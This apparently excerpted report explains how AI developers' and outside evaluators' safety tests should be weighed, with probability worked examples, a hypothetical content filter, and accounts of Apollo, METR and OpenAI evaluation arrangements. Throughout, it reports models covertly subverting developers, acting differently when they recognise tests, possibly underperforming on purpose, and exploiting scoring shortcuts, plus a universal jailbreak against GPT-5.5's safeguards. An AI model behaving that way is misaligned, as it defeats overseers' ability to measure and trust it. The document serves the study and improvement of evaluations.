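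A further condition covers conversations with staff. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark or a misunderstanding, and an attestation also puts the company on record. But the rule could keep a true and important fact out of the report if the only evidence is what someone said.

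Anthropic's word "narrow" is also open to interpretation. The company's redactions to the November assessment covered most of the best evidence, and it could describe all of them as protecting one narrow interest, its lead over competitors. That assessment began two months before the October announcement, so it isn't a clean test of the new terms. A limit on how much of the important evidence a company may remove would be easier to check than a promise to keep redactions narrow.

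### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. The distinction in its title matters because announcements tend to describe access, such as the number of evaluators, the weeks they spent inside and the systems they could see, which doesn't show what they found. If the nonprofit's staff spent a month in the filter company's offices but never compared the test requests with the chatbot's logs, they would have excellent access but no evidence about whether the test was realistic.

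Apollo Research's principles address this by tying the evaluators' work to the developer's specific claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims about "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
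4. If a model did attempt subversion, the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. Suppose OpenAI's records show no attempts at subversion, which appears to support the third claim. If its monitoring detects only one attempt in ten, and a model had made three, the monitoring would miss all three about 73% of the time (0.9³). The empty record would then be weak evidence, so Apollo needs to know how well detection works before it can interpret that record. Apollo and OpenAI should also agree on what counts as a "strong" test before anyone sees the results, because the second claim depends on that definition.

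Cotra doubts that verifying companies' claims is the most useful work at present. Cotra thinks their claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. An evaluator who checks only a company's claims may therefore miss dangers the company has not mentioned. Cotra would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses about the risks, gather evidence in various ways and publish as much of it as they can.

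Apollo's four claims are more specific than the ones Cotra criticises, so the two approaches conflict less than they seem to. An evaluator could test the company's claims and reserve some time for its own questions. METR can do something like this, but only for the OpenAI training run in which it is free to set priorities.

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence. Companies could copy one another's safety practices, which they have trouble sharing privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists with less to gain from fast progress could join the debate about safety standards. Others could also judge the quality of the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. The first reason conflicts with Anthropic's explanation for its redactions, since anything competitors can learn from might also speed them up. This conflict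 should be smaller for details about how a company monitors its models than how it trains them. Cotra notes that METR's own report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code METR had used.

### How working relationships affect what gets published

METR has been unusually open about how its need for companies' cooperation affects its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose,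 and METR then wrote one public report.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits and additions in response to their comments.

Any company could have left the pilot without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR offered this option partly to maintain good relationships. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell from the report whether a fifth joined and then left. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it was.

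Relationships also influenced smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim that one can't defend is good practice. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a customer choosing between two companies would want to know which had better safeguards.

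The pressure continued after the pilot. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted, which suggests that the pressure has limits.

A company could reduce this pressure by giving up control over whether anyone hears about the evaluation. The filter company, for instance, could announce the nonprofit's visit in advance, along with the questions it will answer and a publication date. If no report appeared, customers would know something had gone wrong and could ask both sides why.

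## Deciding which safety claims the evidence can carry

The filter company now has scores from its own sprint, a failed sealed test and a record that outsiders can check, and the nonprofit may soon add its own results. The company has to decide how much it can claim based on each. People who work on AI evaluation disagree about whether a developer's own results can support a safety claim at all.

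### Three views of developers' own tests

On the strictest view, only outsiders can credibly assess a product. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies that test their own systems to companies auditing their own accounts or drug firms approving their own drugs. They accept that some companies' self-evaluations are careful and open, but argue that care can't solve the problem of a company evaluating itself.

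When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the public had to take the company's word that it had addressed a weakness in the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed this for the launch version, but the institute could not properly test that version.

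However, the comparison with drug trials and financial accounts supports a weaker conclusion than the one Goldfarb and colleagues draw. Drug companies run many of the trials of their own products, and regulators review the data. Companies prepare their own accounts, and auditors check them. In both cases, insiders produce much of the evidence and outsiders decide whether to accept it.

The strict view also creates a problem for Goldfarb and colleagues. They work with Forum AI, which builds AI judges meant to grade answers as experts would, and the evidence that these judges work comes from Forum AI's own tests. Forum AI keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. If builders can never credibly assess their own products, readers should dismiss those tests too. Asking someone else to check the tests would be more reasonable.

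The second view is that a developer's tests can support a claim if outsiders can verify them. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help criminals, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators make the company's accountability "more verifiable" without reducing it, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

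Anthropic benefits from this arrangement, but people with less at stake have similar views. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing them. Buck suspects that when AI is most dangerous, outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts that matter, and companies should report the rest. The two jobs also need different skills, since someone good at breaking into a company's computers may not be good at judging its overall risk.

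One objection to verification is that the verifier may be too close to the company, as Gyges argued about METR. The verifier may also base its conclusions on facts it can't publish. Readers then have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty, as they did when Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* finds that companies usually don't explain why they think their results indicate safety, so an outsider could confirm every score in such a report and still not know whether the conclusion followed. These objections apply to particular arrangements, and a company can meet them by choosing a more independent verifier, publishing more facts and explaining its reasoning.

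The most permissive view is that developers' tests are enough for low-stakes or early decisions. Product law often works this way. In the European Union, the maker of a manual wheelchair can declare for itself that the product meets the rules, while the maker of a pacemaker needs an outside body to confirm it. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly notes that a less thorough audit of an AI company may be appropriate when mistakes would do less harm. But it still calls for outsiders to carry out even the least thorough audit, so it doesn't support letting developers test alone.

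The AI Security Institute also adjusts its testing to the level of concern, starting with automated tests that take a few days and moving on to expert work lasting up to several weeks if the results are worrying or surprising. The weakness of this approach is that a falsely reassuring early result ends the testing. The institute acknowledges that its quick tests have low accuracy, and that nobody yet knows how well they predict the results of longer ones.

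An early decision can also have high stakes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Developers should therefore rely on their own tests only when a mistake would do little harm and they could quickly reverse it. A trial of the filter among company staff meets this condition if someone watches what gets through and can stop the trial.

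### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

The value of a pass as evidence depends on how easily an unsafe system could have passed too. Suppose a safe system passes a test 95% of the time, whoever runs it. Suppose also that an unsafe system passes 20% of independent tests but 60% of developer-run tests, because developers tend to choose cases their system handles well. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for AI safety tests.

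The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a pass, and the claim that the system is safe, it is

P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | unsafe)

Multiplying the odds that the system is safe by this ratio gives the new odds. A reader who starts with even odds would reach the following conclusions:

| Result | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the system is safe |
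|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes independent test | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| Passes creator-run test | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 61% |
| Fails creator-run test | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 11% |
| Fails independent test | 5% | 80% | 0.063 | 6% |

If a system passes its developer's own evaluation, that is weak evidence that it is safe. How confident a reader is afterward depends on how confident they were before. Someone who was 90% sure that the system was safe would become 93% sure after it passed the developer's evaluation, or 98% sure if it passed an independent one instead. Someone who was only 10% sure would become 15% or 35% sure.

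Developers can make a test more informative by making it harder for an unsafe system to pass. If a sealed test set and a fixed pass mark cut an unsafe system's chance of passing from 60% to 35%, a pass would raise belief in safety from 50% to 73%. Making the test fairer to safe systems helps much less. Even if safe systems always passed, a pass on the original developer-run test would raise belief only to 62.5%.

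A self-reported failure is much more informative than a pass. Developers report a failure 40% of the time when the system is unsafe and 5% of the time when it is safe, so the odds are 8 to 1 that a system with a reported failure is unsafe. On these figures, the filter team's announcement that its filter failed should persuade readers far more than a pass would have.

The 8 to 1 odds depend on the company having no reason to want a failure. It may have one when testing for dangerous abilities, because a frightening result can advertise how powerful a model is. Transformer quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman making a similar point about "fear-based marketing" while discussing Anthropic's Mythos. If safe systems "failed" 20% of the time for this reason, a reported failure would give odds of only 2 to 1.

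A missing result can also be evidence. Suppose a company publishes every pass but hides half its failures, for safe and unsafe systems alike. A reader who knows that the test took place but sees no result should conclude that the system failed, which again gives odds of 8 to 1 that it is unsafe. However, readers often don't know which tests a company ran, and a company may have other reasons for withholding a result.

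*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Otherwise, companies with bad results would benefit from hiding them. But this assumption can make ratings less credible. Buck reports that AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. An evaluator could instead publish its best estimate and a separate grade for access, so that readers can distinguish a company that did badly from one that disclosed little.

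A well-known criticism of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported the model's safety tests, used the same reasoning. The critic asked whether testing a deceptive, misaligned model would have produced the same card. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the card should not change readers' confidence in the model, however many tests it describes.

Anthropic researchers replied that they had not meant the card's alignment assessment as a safety case. They also argued that they had tested earlier versions of the model, and that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up in at least one of them. This is the right kind of answer because it explains why an unsafe model would probably have looked different. But the argument works only for models that are not very good at deception. Developers could make future system cards more useful by stating, for each test, what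 result they would have expected from an unsafe model.

### Why more trials don't fix a biased test

Test results can be wrong because of sampling error, which depends on which cases happened to be in the test, or because of bias, which pushes every run in the same direction. Running more trials reduces only sampling error.

Suppose a filter misses none of 300 harmful requests. If its true miss rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

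(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

After 300 trials without a miss, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. If the 300 trials were 30 requests in ten wordings each, they might provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and the limit would be about 9.5%.

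Even a true miss rate of 1% may be too high when people can keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose all 300 test requests were plainly worded, but one in five harmful requests from customers is disguised, and the filter misses half of those. The filter then misses at least 10% of the harmful requests customers send. If the team tests another 2,700 plainly worded requests and again sees no misses, the upper limit will fall to 0.1%, but the real miss rate will still be at least 10%.

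OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which scoring biased an estimate. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. People who reviewed the successful runs found that the model had sometimes got credit by exploiting a shortcut, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about six hours. Repeating the test with the same scoring would probably have produced an estimate close to 13 hours again, with more apparent precision.

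### When a model recognises the test

Independent testers can avoid many of a developer's biases, but a model that can detect a test may behave better whoever runs it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages raising the possibility that o3 was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

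Models may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. An evaluator who could only read the model's reasoning would have missed most of this awareness.

The earlier example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose an unsafe model recognises half of all tests and always passes those. In the other half, it passes an independent test 20% of the time, as before. Its overall chance of passing is then

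0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

This is the same as its original chance of passing the creators' test, so independence no longer gives an advantage. The creators' test also gets worse. An unsafe model now passes it 80% of the time, and a pass raises belief in safety only from 50% to 54%.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators who can see only a model's inputs and outputs should always assume that its awareness of being tested affects the results. It wants outsiders to have the model's unedited reasoning, its internal activity, and any tools the developer has for suppressing test awareness. Apollo would itself gain from this access, but some of the evidence comes from developers. For example, when Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Assuming that awareness affects the results is probably too cautious for an ordinary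 mathematics test, where a model has little reason to change its behaviour, but it makes sense for tests of deception.

A reassuring result can still be useful if the evaluator reports how often the model seemed to recognise the test. OpenAI's playbook gives the example of an Apollo Research test in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model kept answering correctly, so it showed little sign of underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, versus 0% in the comparison condition. This makes the result weaker evidence about what GPT-5.5 would do if it believed the situation was real.

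The filter is unlikely to behave well on purpose during a test, but the chatbot behind it might. If the company claims that the chatbot itself refuses to help with weapons, an outside test alone may not be enough to show that it does.

### What each level of assurance requires

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit provides:

| Level | What it requires | Example of a conclusion | What it can still miss |
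|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, use of several versions of the system, some non-public information, and statements from the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, partial access to the system's internals, interviews, internal records, and repeats of some company tests | The company's ability tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
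| AAL-3, high | Several years, full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several separately chosen teams, unannounced inspections, and tests of the hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

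The levels measure confidence in the auditors' conclusion, not the safety of the system, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at that time.

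It also gave very uncertain estimates of the cost: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Even AAL-1 would be hard to justify for the filter, which the contractor would test for $100,000.

Much of the difference between the levels is in how well they guard against what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the whole. An auditor might correctly find that the filter works on the company's main chatbot but not know that a second chatbot runs without it. The company might loosen the filter the week after the audit. Or the filter might classify each message correctly but miss a customer who splits a harmful request between two conversations. Auditors should therefore state the conditions their findings depend on, and the findings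 should lapse when those conditions change.

Evaluations don't always fit one level. METR interviewed staff and examined internal data for its assessment at Anthropic, as AAL-2 would require, but relied on Anthropic's own scores for the unreleased models, which is closer to AAL-1. Buck also criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for combining how facts are generated with how they are analysed. An audit could have excellent analysis of facts that nobody outside the company had checked, and readers couldn't tell this from a single level. Auditors could instead report a level for each major finding.

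### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, starts from the claim and asks which set-up could test it. Much of the advice concerns the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and other software that let a model carry out a task:

| Claim | Suitable set-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do something when pushed | The strongest harness and budget that a capable user could reasonably have | The chatbot can write working malware |
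| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | The new chatbot writes better code than the old one |
| A safeguard withstands attack | The strongest believable attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The filter stops people who disguise requests for weapons instructions |

A result that supports one type of safety claim doesn't necessarily support another. In one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising when the budget ran out. A test at 10 million tokens could have been a fair comparison between models but would have badly understated what they could do. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower limit on the model's ability.

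For safeguards, the playbook describes how the institute strengthened the GPT-5.5 jailbreak by using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build a custom harness that applied the same bypass throughout long conversations. Testing with simple prompts alone would have supported only a claim about people who use simple prompts. OpenAI also warns that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is. That is true, but developers have an interest in making this point, so the evaluator should choose the budget and explain which attackers could match it.

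The playbook then recommends that evaluators check for five things that can distort a score. A model may exploit a shortcut in the scoring, refuse to attempt the task, already know the answers, or underperform on purpose, and some test problems may be broken. Some of these faults raise the score and others lower it, so evaluators need to report how many results each fault affected and how correcting for it changed the score.

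OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models' abilities through Codex. A stronger harness tends to reveal more dangerous abilities, which makes safety claims harder to support, even though the request might look like promotion. A bigger limitation is that the playbook is not meant to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, where it matters most whether a model recognizes that it is being tested.

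### From evidence to wording

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, limit what papers can claim according to who can check their evidence. A claim would get full support if the researchers publish enough for anyone to rerun the test, and strong but qualified support if only confidential reviewers can see the evidence. If no outsider can see it, the claim could appear as background but couldn't be used to justify a release or show that a model is below a danger threshold.

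They also distinguish a description, such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on a named test, from a judgement that the model is safe enough. This distinction is also useful for reading companies' announcements, which often move straight from a true description to a judgement it doesn't support.

But evidence that anyone can check may still be poor. The filter team could publish everything about its sprint, and its best development score would still be too high. The permitted wording therefore has to depend on how the team produced the result as well as on who can check it:

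| Evidence | Permitted wording | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration sprint only | "During development, this version caught *x* of *y* known cases" | A success rate for new cases |
| Sealed test by the creators | "In our own test on unseen cases, this version scored *x* against a pass mark of *y*" | "Independently tested", or claims about other kinds of case |
| Legibility evaluation passed | "Outside readers could follow and reproduce our results" | "Outsiders found the system safe" |
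| Independent test | "An outside evaluator measured *x* for this version, on cases it chose" | The same score in everyday use |
| Independent test with inside access | "The evaluator also checked the version in use and compared the test cases with real ones" | "Safe", without a named harm, level and conditions |

The wording in the last row applies only if the evaluator made those checks. A legibility evaluation can accompany any of the other kinds of evidence. It gives readers more reason to trust a reported score, but doesn't improve the score.

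Suppose the nonprofit tests the new version of the filter on 200 plainly worded requests for weapons instructions, and the filter catches 193 (96.5%). The 95% interval is 93% to 98%, which supports the claim of fewer than 15 misses in 100 but not the original claim of fewer than five. The nonprofit's two embedded evaluators then search the chatbot's logs and find 50 real requests for weapons instructions. The filter catches only 39 of them (78%, with an interval of 65% to 87%), mainly because customers disguise what they want.

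Inside access has narrowed what the company can claim. It can still report the 96.5% figure, but only for plainly worded requests. It can't claim that the filter misses fewer than 15 in 100 of the requests customers actually send.

Each result also needs a caveat. *Frontier AI Auditing* and OpenAI's playbook both ask for details of this kind, and *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things a report should cover: who the auditors were, the scope, the methods, the access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. It found that most existing reports left out important details, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. For the filter, the caveats might read:

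| Result | Caveat |
|---|---|
| Old version caught 54 of 60 validation requests | "We picked this version from up to six because it did best on these requests. It will probably do worse on new ones." |
| Old version caught 84 of 100 sealed requests | "This was below our pass mark of 92. Our own staff wrote the requests and ran the test, which did not include disguised wording." |
| 19 of 20 outside readers reproduced the score of 84 | "The readers checked our record, not whether the requests were realistic. The score they reproduced was a failure." |
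| New version caught 193 of 200 requests in the nonprofit's test | "The nonprofit wrote the requests and took no payment. All were plainly worded and in English. The result no longer applies if we change the filter or its threshold." |
| New version caught 39 of 50 requests from the logs | "The evaluators searched our logs for these and may have missed the best-disguised ones, so the true rate could be lower. We removed customers' messages from the report, so readers cannot check the labels." |

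The company shouldn't be able to remove the evaluators' caveats. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. METR put its caveat about Anthropic's redactions at the top of its November assessment, so even someone who read only the first paragraph would have known that the main conclusions rested on hidden evidence.

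Caveats also need to stay with the number. If the company's press release gives the 96.5% and its website explains the disguised requests, many people will see only the first. An announcement that uses the evidence fairly could be quite short:

> In an outside test, the new filter caught 193 of 200 plainly worded requests for weapons instructions, but only 39 of 50 real requests that the evaluators found in our logs. We will try it with our own staff, but we do not yet have the evidence to rely on it for customers.
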